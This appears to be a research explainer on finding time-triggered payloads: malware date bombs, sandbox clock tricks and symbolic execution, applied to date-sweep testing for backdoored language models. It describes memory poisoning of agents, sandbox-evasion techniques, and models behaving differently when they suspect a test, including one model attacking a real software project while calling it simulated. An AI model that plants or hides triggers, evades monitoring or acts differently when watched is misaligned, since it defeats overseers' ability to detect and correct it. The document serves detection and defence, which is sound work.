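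The team tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory, and measured each stage separately. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, and the attack succeeded in only 15 of the 200 cases that aimed to change an agent's actions. When the system retrieved a false memory in a later agent task, the agent took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

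The behavior in these cases depends on the subject of a later conversation, but it could also depend on a date, as in the earlier example of an agent that changes suppliers. Further training might leave the false memory in place. But an investigator can run the same task with and without the stored memories and, if the behavior disappears without them, look for the entry that caused it. That entry may resemble an ordinary preference, so it helps if the system records which document or conversation each memory came from.

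Some backdoor designs need both a trained model and a memory. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, the weights contain a set of responses, and the agent's memory records which stage the attack has reached. Each response can record a different stage, which the agent reads in its next session. Testing the model with an empty memory would reach only the first stage, and inspecting only the memory might not reveal what a recorded stage makes the model do.

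### Who controls the time during a test

Analysts who test software for time bombs try to control every source the program can get the time from. The table lists four of these sources with their nearest equivalents for a language model. A tester who runs the model on their own computer can control nearly all of these equivalents, while one who uses a company's chatbot may control only the conversation.

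| Time source in software | Nearest equivalent for a model | Who controls it during a test |
|---|---|---|
| System clock: the computer's current date and time | The date in the system prompt, timestamps on messages and files, and the output of a clock tool | The tester, if they run the surrounding software; otherwise the company that provides the product |
| Timer: the time since a chosen starting point | Gaps between timestamps, the length of the conversation, or a count in added code or memory | The tester controls the conversation; whoever runs the system controls added code and memory |
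| Boot time: when the computer last started | The start of the conversation, or the last time the system loaded the model; a memory store survives both | The tester can start a new conversation, but can reload the model or clear all its memory only with access to the system |
| Network time: the time according to an outside server | Search results, news and other live pages that reveal the date | The outside websites, unless the tester blocks access or substitutes saved pages |

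## How do analysts expose timed code by changing the clock?

Analysts usually run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated computer whose monitoring software records what the program does. Most sandboxes are virtual machines, computers that exist only in software, so an analyst can set the clock to any date or make it run faster. Running the program once with the clock set to a late enough date is enough to expose a threshold like the one in the navigation app.

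Speeding up the clock lets a single run pass through every day of a year, but it can still miss code triggered by an exact or recurring date. Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues (2006) explain in *Temporal Search* why this method fails on Kama Sutra, a Windows worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer). Kama Sutra deletes files on the 3rd of every month, but it checks the day only once, 30 minutes after it infects the computer or after the computer restarts.

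Suppose an analyst infects a virtual machine on 1 January and speeds up its clock so that the next year passes in an hour. The worm's 30-minute wait ends after about 0.2 seconds. It then checks the date, which is still the 1st, and never checks again. The clock passes the 3rd of the month twelve times, but the worm deletes no files.

A very fast clock causes other problems. A worm may run hundreds of tasks at once, which a busy virtual machine can't keep up with, so the critical moment may pass before the worm's code runs. Programs can also detect a large speed-up fairly easily. Even if the payload does appear, the analyst still doesn't know the trigger condition. If files vanish on 3 January, the trigger could be the 3rd of any month, 3 January only, or two days after infection.

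### Finding the clock in memory

*Temporal Search* changes the speed of time only slightly, to find where the operating system keeps the time and then follow that value to the decisions that depend on it. Crandall and colleagues modeled this on the response to a worm called Sober.X, but wanted to find the trigger dates faster. Antivirus analysts had worked out by hand, months in advance, that the worm would start fetching new instructions from certain web addresses in January 2006, and the companies hosting those sites blocked the addresses.

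An operating system keeps time by counting. In the Linux version tested, a timer interrupted the processor 100 times a second, and each time the system added a fixed amount to several counters in memory. The search for these counters begins with four runs of about eight seconds, each with time passing at a different rate, and the experiments changed the rate by roughly 10 to 35%. The tool counts how often each memory location changes and keeps the 100 locations whose counts follow the rate most closely. One of them, the Linux counter of interrupts since startup, changed 677, 765, 846 and 937 times in the four runs.

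Changing the rate separates clocks from other regular activity. A program repeating the same work also updates memory steadily, but its pace depends on the processor's speed. When the team compared the counts with real time on a Windows machine busy running Kama Sutra, 202 false candidates ranked above the group containing the real clocks, but that group ranked first when they compared the same counts with the altered time. The change in rate only has to exceed the clock's own error, typically no more than 2%, so it can be much harder to notice than making a year pass in an hour.

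Next, the tool checks that each candidate keeps counting up. The interrupt counter goes up by 1 with each update, and a microsecond counter goes up by 10,000. Another candidate goes down by 1 and then up by 1 because it is a lock that marks part of the system as busy or free, and ten updates are enough to rule it out.

The counter for whole seconds is harder to find because it changes only about eight times in a run. Linux increases it when the microsecond counter reaches one million, so a hundred times a second the tool detects a comparison that checks whether the microsecond counter is still at 999,999 or below. The team inverted the result, so the processor treated "yes" as "no". The seconds counter then went up a hundred times a second, and the team found it by repeating the first step.

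Once the clocks are located, the tool labels every value the program reads from them and keeps the label when the program copies the value or does arithmetic with it. If a labeled value reaches a comparison that determines what runs next, the tool reports the comparison. This is a form of symbolic execution, which can also solve for the dates that satisfy the comparison. An analyst can then invert the comparison so that the program takes its next action without waiting for the date.

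In 2006, the tool automated only the rate test and the check of the counting. The researchers did the inversions by hand, including the one that revealed the seconds counter. They also had to work out each worm's timetable and separate the worms' comparisons from those of Windows, whose desktop clock produced several every minute.

### Results for six worms

| Worm | Date condition | What the tool found |
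|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Spreads until the 20th of the month, then attacks a White House internet address until the 28th | Both days |
| Blaster.E | Attacks a website from the 16th of any month, and on every day from September to December | The day, but not the months |
| Klez.A | Damages files on the 13th of every other month, starting in January | The day, but not the months |
| MyParty.A | Spreads only from 25 to 29 January 2002 | The days, but not the month or a usable check on the year |
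| Kama Sutra | Deletes files on the 3rd, if its single check falls on that day | Nothing useful |
| Sober.X | Acts 23, 68 and 69 days after 29 October 2005 | Nothing useful |

The tool missed months and years because of how software converts a count into a calendar date. For example, to convert day 400, counting from 0 on 1 January 1970, one loop subtracts 365 for the first year and adds 1 to the year. A second loop subtracts 31 for January and adds 1 to the month. That leaves 4, and since days of the month start at 1, the date is 5 February 1971.

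The program calculates the day of the month by subtracting from the original count, so the day keeps the count's label. The year has no label because the program gets it by adding 1 each time the loop runs. The clock affects only how many times the loop runs, and the tool followed values but not this indirect influence. Crandall and colleagues concluded from manual analysis that a tool able to follow both would have found every date condition in the six worms.

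The tool in *Temporal Search* could not follow the date conversions in Kama Sutra and Sober.X, which were written in Visual Basic, a programming language that represents dates as text. It also did not trace Kama Sutra's 30-minute wait, which would have required following a different Windows counter that many other parts of the system use. *Temporal Search* explains why a fast clock misses Kama Sutra, but its tool did not find the worm's trigger date either.

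Sober.X gets the time from a list of 40 internet time servers, not from the computer's clock. Setting the virtual machine's clock to January 2006 would have had no effect, so the researchers redirected the worm's requests to their own computer, which supplied the time.

The test network's replies also affected the results. Code Red tries to connect to other computers, and at first the test network sent no reply when an address didn't exist. The worm's tasks stopped to wait, so the team wrongly concluded that Code Red checks the date only once. After the team added realistic refusals, each task checked the date again after every connection attempt. Blaster.E does check only once, at infection or restart. Slowing its spread could therefore make an attack worse, because more computers would become infected after the critical date.

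### Code that outlasts the test

Setting the correct date doesn't help if the test ends too early. For *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues sent public analysis services a harmless program that contacted the researchers' server every ten seconds. Over the following month, 32 sandboxes ran it, and 23 ran it only once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) gives one to two minutes as the standard run time.

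The simplest way for a program to outlast such a test is to have the operating system pause it for a long time. A sandbox can intercept this sleep request and wake the program at once, but only four of the 32 sandboxes shortened sleeps.

Stalling code fills the time with pointless work, so there is no sleep for analysts to skip. *The Power of Procrastination* (Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel, 2011) defines it as code that takes a significant amount of time and runs much more slowly in a sandbox than on an ordinary computer. The paper's example, from malware (malicious software) that antivirus tools call DelfInj, repeats a loop 15 million times. On each pass, it calls Windows twice to get the time since the computer started, then ignores the results.

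The loop takes milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The researchers estimated that it would take about ten hours in their sandbox, Anubis, because Anubis recorded information before and after every such request, for a total of 60 million log operations. Changing the date would not help, because the loop doesn't depend on it.

HASTEN, an extension to Anubis, checks every five seconds whether a program is making progress, judging by its requests to the operating system. If it isn't, HASTEN looks for the loop responsible and reduces the logging for that part of the code. If the program still makes no progress, HASTEN forces it out of the loop.

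Leaving a loop early can reveal the sandbox or crash the program. DelfInj's counter, for example, would stop short of 15 million, and later code could check it. HASTEN therefore marks every value that the loop changes. If the program later uses one of these values in a comparison, HASTEN pauses the program, calculates the correct value on a normal processor, and lets the program continue.

The team tested HASTEN on 29,102 malware samples that were still running when the sandbox's four minutes ended. HASTEN flagged 9,826 of them for making too little progress and found a loop in 6,237 of those. In 1,552 cases it exposed new behavior, such as network traffic or changes to files, even after the team allowed for differences between repeated runs. Forcing a program out of a loop was the riskier method, and 277 of the 2,467 runs that used it ended in an error.

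Some of the 1,552 programs may have been slow for innocent reasons, but 543 of them called one of two Windows functions more than 5,000 times in a loop with no apparent purpose, which looks deliberate.

### How a program can detect a false clock

A program can detect a skipped sleep if, for example, it asks for a ten-minute sleep at 12:00 and wakes when the clock still shows 12:00. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2020), a catalogue entry last updated in May 2026, lists programs that check for this. ThiefQuest reads the time before and after a sleep and compares the difference with the length of sleep it requested.

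When a sandbox skips a program's wait, it can keep the clock consistent by moving it forward by the skipped time. Pepper, a tool Maffia, Nisi and colleagues built for *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), shortens the wait, keeps a running total of the skipped time, and adds that total to the time whenever the program checks the clock.

The correction has to reach every clock the program can read. EvilBunny, another program in MITRE's list, takes the time from three Windows functions before and after a sleep, and stops if the readings suggest a sandbox. If a sandbox moves the date and time forward by ten minutes but leaves the count of milliseconds since startup unchanged, the two won't match. The program could still detect the change by checking an outside time server, even if all the clocks inside the machine match.

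A patent from the security company FireEye, *Detecting delayed activation malware using a run-time monitoring agent and time-dilation logic*, keeps false times consistent by having one component calculate them for several monitoring points. It also adds the first delay to later answers. If a program receives a time two days ahead and requests the time again a minute later, it gets a time two days and one minute after its first request.

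A program can also check for monitoring by timing a short piece of its own work, since monitoring can make some operations take far longer than they would on an ordinary computer. Programs usually measure this time with a processor counter that goes up with every clock tick. When a program reads the counter twice within 50 instructions, Pepper reports a shorter interval than the one that passed.

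Maffia and colleagues tested how much such corrections matter by running samples with and without them. Of the samples that read the processor's counter, only 6% behaved the same in both runs. For a common Windows function that reads the time since startup, about 92% behaved the same whether or not Pepper altered the value it returned. Ordinary programs use that function to estimate how long a task will take or to check whether the user is idle. Reading a clock is therefore weak evidence of evasion, but a change in behavior when only the clock reading changes is much stronger evidence.

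Language models can now do some of this work. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes ABLE, a system that writes rules to bypass a program's checks for a sandbox, including checks unrelated to time. It succeeded with 79% of 334 malware samples, but needed 13,778 runs of at most 200 seconds each, or about 41 runs per sample.

### How common is delayed execution?

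The best measurements come from a 2021 study in which Küchler and colleagues ran about 86,000 malicious programs for up to 15 minutes each. They found that 14% requested at least one sleep, but only 3.1% of all the programs slept for more than three minutes in total, and 2.3% for more than ten. A sandbox that doesn't skip sleeps would therefore miss the behavior of two or three programs in a hundred.

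Maffia and colleagues found the processor-counter check in 5.9% of malware from 2016 to 2020. Sleeping or waiting to outlast the sandbox was among the ten most common techniques only in malware from groups that carry out long, targeted attacks, and 2.3% of those samples used it. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Red Report 2026 Shows Attackers Favor Stealth Over Disruption* reports that sandbox evasion was the fourth most common technique in malware that the security company Picus analyzed in 2025, but that category includes many tricks unrelated to time.

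These figures don't show how many programs have date triggers. Küchler and colleagues found that 98% of the code that ran within 15 minutes had already run in the first two. A payload set for 2028 would not run in either period, so this percentage doesn't show that short tests are enough to find one. Less than a quarter of the code they could identify in the programs' memory ran. The share was about the same for harmless programs, so unused code isn't suspicious in itself, but it could contain a payload.

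### Reproducing events as well as dates

Besides controlling every source of time, a tester has to put events in the right order. The table gives a suitable test for four programs, two of them from MITRE's list.

| Program | Condition | A test that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| GoldMax | A stored date and time | Run the program with the clock past that date |
| XCSSET | 12 hours after the creation of a certain file | Wait until the file exists, then move the clock forward by more than 12 hours |
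| Kama Sutra | The 3rd of the month, 30 minutes after infection or restart | Set the clock to the 3rd, restart, and let 30 minutes pass on the machine's clock |
| Sober.X | A number of days since 29 October 2005, according to time servers | Answer the worm's requests with the chosen date |

As with the waiting period in Sharp7Extend, moving the clock before XCSSET starts would achieve nothing.

Moving the clock also leaves the machine's files with their old dates, so the machine seems to have been idle since those dates. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) reports that malware increasingly checks whether a computer looks used, for instance by examining its browser history, event logs and files. An analyst can make the machine look used by simulating ordinary activity on the dates the clock skipped.

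An analyst who doesn't know the trigger condition has to try combinations of dates and events. This would expose the Kama Sutra worm fairly quickly. The analyst could restart the machine on each of 31 consecutive dates and let half an hour pass on its clock each time. With the clock running at 60 times normal speed, the waiting would take about 16 minutes in total. The same test would miss a worm that waited an hour before checking the date.

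## Does changing the date shown to a model reveal a date trigger?

Changing the date can reveal a trigger if the test includes a date that meets the condition, a task that brings out the payload, and a check that can detect the payload. A date sweep runs a model on the same tasks under many stated dates and compares its behavior. Changing the stated date is much easier than changing a program's clock because the tester mostly edits text.

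A literature search up to early December 2026 found no study that ran a full date sweep to look for an unknown trigger. Two 2026 studies covered every day of at least a year, but they measured how a harmless date affects ordinary models and did not look for a backdoor.

### Setting up a date sweep

Suppose a tester wants to check a coding model for a trigger on any date from 2027 to 2036. The tester collects ordinary tasks, such as writing a login page, and runs each one once with today's date in the context and once with the date being tested. Everything else stays the same, so the difficulty of the task can't explain a difference between the answers.

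The tester then has to make sure that the new date reaches the model. In many systems, a chat template (code that turns a conversation into the model's input) inserts the date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that templates handle the date differently. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 copies it from the computer's clock. The one for Llama 3.1 gives 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies a date. Those for the Granite and Mistral models they tested leave the date out if the tester supplies a system prompt. A tester who changed only the computer's clock would therefore test Llama 3.2 on each intended date but Llama 3.1 on 26 July 2024 every time. The tester can catch this mistake by saving the complete input of each run and checking the date in it.

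A company that hosts a model may add a date that outsiders can't change. Willison (2025) found that GPT-5 received the current date in a hidden prompt even when he supplied his own system prompt. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user told several models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date when asked, but GPT-5-mini answered 12 February. An outside tester may therefore be running every task with two conflicting dates. The company itself could properly test a range of dates.

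If the model can list files, read logs or run a clock command, the dates it finds that way must be consistent with the stated date. The tester can shift all these dates by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between them, and correct any weekdays mentioned in the text.

The format of the date matters too, because a trigger might respond to "2027-07-14" but not to "July 14, 2027". The six models Zahran and colleagues tested use several such formats. A sweep should start with the format the model will receive in real use, then add others.

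A clean comparison model shows how often the suspicious behavior appears without a backdoor. It should be as similar to the suspect model as possible, but if both were derived from the same original model, they may both have its backdoor.

The tester also has to decide in advance what to count, such as vulnerabilities that a security scanner finds in the code. Asking which of two answers is better would flag nearly every date. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each model's answers to the same request under different dates between 2024 and 2026. When the answers differed, GPT-5.4 judged one better in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model, although nobody had planted a trigger. A security scanner alone is too narrow, because it would miss a model that sends passwords to an outside server. The tester should therefore save every answer and action and check them for several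 kinds of harm.

### How many runs does a sweep need?

The following example assumes, for illustration, that the payload appears in half of the runs that meet the trigger condition and that similar behavior appears by chance in 1% of all other runs.

The calculation also treats the runs as independent. Five runs of the same task aren't independent if the model always chooses the most probable next word. When Zahran and colleagues repeated runs this way with the same date and settings, the answers matched character for character. The five runs for each date should therefore use different tasks or let the model choose words with some randomness.

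Ten years contain about 3,650 dates, so five runs per date make 18,250 runs. On the trigger date, the chance of seeing the payload at least once is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

On an innocent date, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Flagging every date with at least one hit out of five wrongly flags about 179 of 3,650 dates. Requiring two hits cuts this to about 4, but lowers the chance of catching the trigger date to 81%.

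Flagging every date with at least one hit and then retesting those dates works better. Twenty new runs on each of about 180 dates add only 3,600 runs. The trigger date should give about ten hits in its 20 runs, while most other dates give none. If the tester requires at least four hits, the trigger date passes 99.9% of the time, and there is less than a 1% chance that any of the other dates passes. The first five runs can't count toward the four hits, because the tester chose these dates for having a hit in those runs.

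Other kinds of trigger need very different numbers of runs.

| Trigger | What to test | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One exact date in ten years | 3,650 dates, five runs each | 18,250 |
| Any date after a threshold | One late date, then about 12 halvings, 20 runs each | 260 |
| One day of every month | The 31 days of one long month, five runs each | 155 |
| One exact date combined with one of 1,000 topics | 3.65 million combinations, five runs each | About 18 million |

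The threshold search uses 20 runs per date because a single error would send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. With five runs, a date past the threshold would appear not to trigger the behavior 3% of the time. The third row would test for a condition like the Kama Sutra worm's, without the restarts and half-hour waits.

At one run per second, the sweep for an exact date would take about five hours, and the sweep that tests each date with each of 1,000 topics would take about seven months. If a tester can narrow the topics to ten plausible ones, the second sweep would take about two days.

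These results depend heavily on the assumed 50% rate. After ordinary later training, some of the coding backdoors described earlier worked only about 7% of the time. At that rate, five runs on the right date would have only a 30% chance of showing the payload at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take 42 runs per date, as calculated earlier, or about 153,000 runs in total. This larger sweep would also wrongly flag about 1,260 dates.

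Testing several wordings of the date multiplies the number of runs by the number of wordings. The tester could instead use a different wording in each of the five runs. But if the trigger responds to only one wording, only one run can reveal it, and the chance of detection falls from 97% to 50%.

A sweep of future dates would also miss a trigger like the one for 1984. Testing one date from each year from 1900 through 2100, with five runs per date, would add 1,005 runs.

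### How much do answers change with a harmless date?

Zahran and colleagues tested six models on multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, instruction following and Python programming. For each combination of model and test, they ran 96 items under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Typically, 6.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect when the date changed. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about the same share as changing how many requests the computer processed together.

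Most of these changes cancel out in the total score. The small model SmolLM3-3B switched between right and wrong on 20.5% of the programming problems, but its total score moved by only 3.5 percentage points. The wording of answers changed more often than their correctness. Depending on the model, 38% to 81% of answers differed between two dates, so a tester who treats any difference in the text as suspicious would flag almost every date.

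The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. When Llama 3.1 received a date in the year 3846, 36 of its multiple-choice answers went from right to wrong and only one went from wrong to right. If the date had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion tries. A payload that appears often should produce a similar imbalance, with many safe answers becoming unsafe and few unsafe answers becoming safe.

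In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst day reached 14 percentage points in mathematics and 7 in programming, or 12 of the programming test's 164 problems. Chance alone would produce some gap across 366 dates.

These programming tests would not have revealed a backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable code, because they check only whether a program gives the right results. The same runs could have been used to search for a trigger if a security scanner had also checked the code.

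Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no dates that help or harm models in general. On the multiple-choice tests, a date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, which is close to chance, and the result held for models from the same family. Subtracting the clean model's result for 3 March from the suspect model's result for the same date therefore won't remove the noise. The clean model is more useful for estimating the overall background rate and for spotting legitimate changes, such as a new tax rule, that should affect both models.

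A cheaper first pass can avoid writing thousands of full answers. Zahran and colleagues ranked all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 by how much each one changed the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). They took the answer written under a baseline date and calculated

D(d) = Σₜ wₜ Σᵥ P₀,ₜ(v) log [P₀,ₜ(v) / P_d,ₜ(v)]

Here P₀,ₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t under the baseline date, and P_d,ₜ(v) is its probability under date d. The result is zero if the date makes no difference. The weight wₜ shrinks by a factor of 1.1 at each position, so the first seven or eight tokens carry about half of the total weight.

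This method suits a payload that changes the start of an answer, such as a refusal or a prepared command. A vulnerability 200 words into a program would hardly affect D, and a tester looking for one would have to give later tokens more weight. After ranking the dates, Zahran and colleagues fully tested the top six for each combination of model and test. None caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

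The ranking also shows why the assumed 1% background rate may not hold for every date. January dates changed the output of Llama 3.2 about five times as much as a typical date did, while for two other models the year mattered most. If some dates that are not triggers produce the scored behavior more often than others, those dates may pass the second round of testing too. The tester should then try other wordings of the date and new tasks, and check whether the behavior also appears on neighboring days.

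Companies and researchers have already tested models on many different days, but those tests are hard to use as a sweep of past dates because the records often omit the date shown to the model. Zahran and colleagues found that none of 11 widely used evaluation tools fixes the date by default, and few save the complete prompt. They also checked 16 research papers that used models with automatic dates, and none stated the date the model received.

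### Dates that a model rejects

Some dates make a model refuse a task or dispute the date. To find the most disruptive dates, Zahran and colleagues ran a guided search over about 3.7 million date strings from the years 0 to 9999. The chosen dates caused significant losses, of up to 36.5 percentage points, only in the two Llama models. Refusals caused much of the loss. One answer included the objection that the model's knowledge ended in December 2023 and the current year was 3846. With a date in 1963, the smaller Llama model began an essay with the claim that the date was not valid because it came before the birth of the computer.

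A refusal can hide a trigger. If the payload is vulnerable code and the model declines to write any code, the security scanner finds nothing. The tester should record a refusal as a failed test and repeat the task, perhaps with different wording.

Both Llama templates give December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, directly above the current date. When the team moved that cutoff so that 1941 and 1963 came after it, most of the smaller model's losses disappeared. A tester could adjust the stated cutoff in extra runs, although this changes a second part of the prompt. The other four models' templates also state a cutoff, but unusual dates did not make those models refuse test questions in the same way.

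The largest drops in score depended on the full date, not the year alone. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered the larger Llama model's score in mathematics or multiple-choice questions by more than 5.2 percentage points. Specific dates in 1342 and 3846 lowered its scores on those tests by 28.1 and 36.5 points. A sweep that tries one day per year can therefore miss such an effect, even when it includes the right year.

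An agent can also suspect that it is in a simulation because of how time passes. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents looked after a crew. Early agents reported that they were in a simulation because the timestamps counted up from zero, two readings showed the same time, and the crew had placeholder names. The researchers then introduced calendar dates, realistic names and a clock that advanced slightly with every action. In 672 later runs, only three of the agents' reports contained the word "simulation" or a related word, and no agent claimed in its report to be in one. The count covers only these written reports, so it doesn't rule out suspicions elsewhere.

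### Tests that a model recognizes

A model may treat a task as a test even if it accepts the date. If it then behaves more carefully, the payload may disappear along with other harmful behavior. The payload would in effect need both the right date and a setting that looks real. In the earlier example, if treating the task as a test lowered the payload rate on the trigger date from 50% to 10%, the chance of seeing the payload at least once in five runs would fall from 97% to 41%.

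Experiments that steer a model's activations provide some evidence for this effect. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying it suspected a test made it more likely to take harmful actions in some scenarios.

Comparing runs with and without such suspicions gives weaker evidence, because the runs may differ in other ways. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. In one run that broke this pattern, the model poured a liquid after its reasoning had identified a simulation, noted that refusing might be correct, and guessed that the test called for pouring.

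An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute shows that suspicion can also have the opposite effect. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project during a cybersecurity test, while its output described the real people involved as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model adopted this explanation because it allowed the task to continue. A model might therefore be more likely to carry out a payload if it treats the consequences as unreal.

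Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and its reasoning included the possibility of a test of its alignment (whether it would act as its developers intend) in only 2%. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often, but they also recognized the purpose of the test far more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, yet it still delivered the attack in 32%.

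A date sweep raises the same problem if the model shows more suspicion at later dates. Suppose it mentions a possible test in 5% of runs dated 2027 and 60% of runs dated 2036. Finding no payload in the 2036 runs would then be weaker evidence against a trigger than finding none in the same number of 2027 runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that similar doubts led an outside evaluator to decline to judge a leading model's alignment, because the model so often said it was being tested.

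Counting such statements gives only a minimum for how often a model recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked after a task, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking afterward can also prompt a suspicion that played no part in the original answer, so neither rate shows exactly how often recognizing a test affected the model's answers.

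### What more realistic tests can repair

More realistic tests can reduce these suspicions. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used one model to simulate the users and tools that another model interacted with. In their improved version, the simulating model wrote several drafts of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticized them and chose the most realistic.

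They then showed the tested model a record of a test beside a record of real use and asked it which looked more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the test 50% of the time.

| Tested model | Chose the original test | Chose the improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

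All four models still rated the improved tests as artificial in most comparisons. In a separate set of coding tests, running the models inside real coding tools such as Claude Code also helped, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

Greater realism also changed which behaviors the tests brought out. Worrying behavior became less common in GPT-5.5, partly because the realistic versions left out the blunt requests and dramatic situations that had provoked it. It became more common in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often went along with harmful requests inside routine work. In a date sweep, a more realistic setting could similarly remove the task that brings out a payload. The tester should make each scenario realistic once and reuse it with different dates, because rewriting it for every date would make it impossible to tell whether the date or the wording caused a change.

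Real work is a good source of such scenarios. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK institute took tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code and ran them in a test environment. Either the environment or the task can make a model suspect that it is being tested, and the paper distinguishes the two. Suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable when the task involves a rare, high-stakes situation. Testing whether a model writes vulnerable code for login pages largely avoids this problem, because developers ask models for login pages every day.

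Future dates are harder to make convincing. A tester can move the timestamps in a 2026 project to 2034, but the project would still use software versions from 2026, and nobody can supply real news from 2034. Blocking web access prevents online content from contradicting the fake date, but it also rules out tasks that need the web. The tester can reduce the problem by repeating the sweep every year with that year's real projects and news, concentrating on dates in the next 12 months.

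### How much a silent sweep rules out

A tester can reset the date more easily for a model than for a program. The tester doesn't have to restart a machine or wait for its clock to move, and can do thousands of runs at the same time. A model without tools also has no outside clock or time server to check.

A silent run usually tells an analyst less about a model than about a program. If a program always acts when its date comparison is true, one run on the right date settles the matter, provided the program reaches the comparison. A model may produce the payload only some of the time. Five silent runs on a date rule out, with 95% confidence, only payload rates above

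1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

Twenty runs with no detected payload lower the limit to about 14%. Both limits apply only to the tasks and wordings in those runs, and only if the scoring method could detect the payload. A model that writes safe login pages under all 3,650 dates could still write vulnerable payment code under one of them.

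## How does symbolic execution recover a trigger date from code?

Symbolic execution uses a program's code to work out which dates matter, whereas changing the clock tests only the dates an analyst chooses. It runs the program with an unknown in place of the date and collects the conditions that lead to each path. For each path, software called a solver then searches for a date that meets those conditions.

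In *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, Bailey and Nicholas (2025) give an example with a number instead of a date. A function doubles x and does something unusual if the result is 12. Symbolic execution reaches this check with the condition 2x = 12, and the solver returns x = 6. Researchers proposed the method in the 1970s, but it became practical only when solvers improved.

### From a clock call to a date

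MineSweeper, a tool from 2007, uses this method to find triggers in malware. Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, explain it with a worm that floods a website with traffic at a particular time:

```
now = local_time()
if now.day == 9:
    if now.hour == 10:
        if now.month == 11:
            if now.minute == 6:
                attack(site)
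```

The user first chooses which inputs MineSweeper should treat as unknown. Here the input is the result of GetLocalTime, a Windows function that writes the current date and time into a 16-byte block of memory. After the call finishes, MineSweeper replaces each of those bytes with an unknown. Instructions that don't use the unknowns run normally.

When the program compares the day with 9, the answer could be yes or no. MineSweeper records a condition for each answer, day = 9 and day ≠ 9, and sends both to the solver. Both are possible, so it adds both paths to its list of paths to explore. At every later check that depends on the clock, it splits the path again and adds the new condition to the ones it has already collected. The four checks produce five paths:

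| Conditions collected | Attack? |
|---|---|
| day ≠ 9 | No |
| day = 9, hour ≠ 10 | No |
| day = 9, hour = 10, month ≠ 11 | No |
| day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11, minute ≠ 6 | No |
| day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11, minute = 6 | Yes |

For the last path, the solver returns 10:06 on 9 November. MineSweeper runs the worm again in a controlled environment, intercepts its request for the time, and supplies this date and time. The attack begins, and the analyst can observe it.

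The attack is triggered in only one of the 525,600 minutes in a year, so an analyst is very unlikely to find it by guessing. None of the collected conditions involves the year, so the analyst also learns that the attack would recur every 9 November, which a lucky guess would not reveal.

Malware rarely comes with source code, and its makers often compress or scramble the program to make it hard to read. MineSweeper therefore runs the program in an emulator, software that imitates a whole computer, and examines the machine instructions just before they run. By then, a compressed program has unpacked itself.

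### Two worms and their dates

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on four real programs, two of which had time triggers.

| Program | Input treated as unknown | Branches that depend on it | Total time | Instructions run on unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetSky, an email worm | Date and time | 6 | 9 minutes | 0.00040% |
| MyDoom, an email worm | Date and time | 11 | 28 minutes | 0.00136% |
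| TFN, a tool for flooding websites | Network messages | 14 | 21 minutes | 0.00052% |
| Perfect Keylogger, which records typing | Window title | 2 | 2 minutes | 0.00508% |

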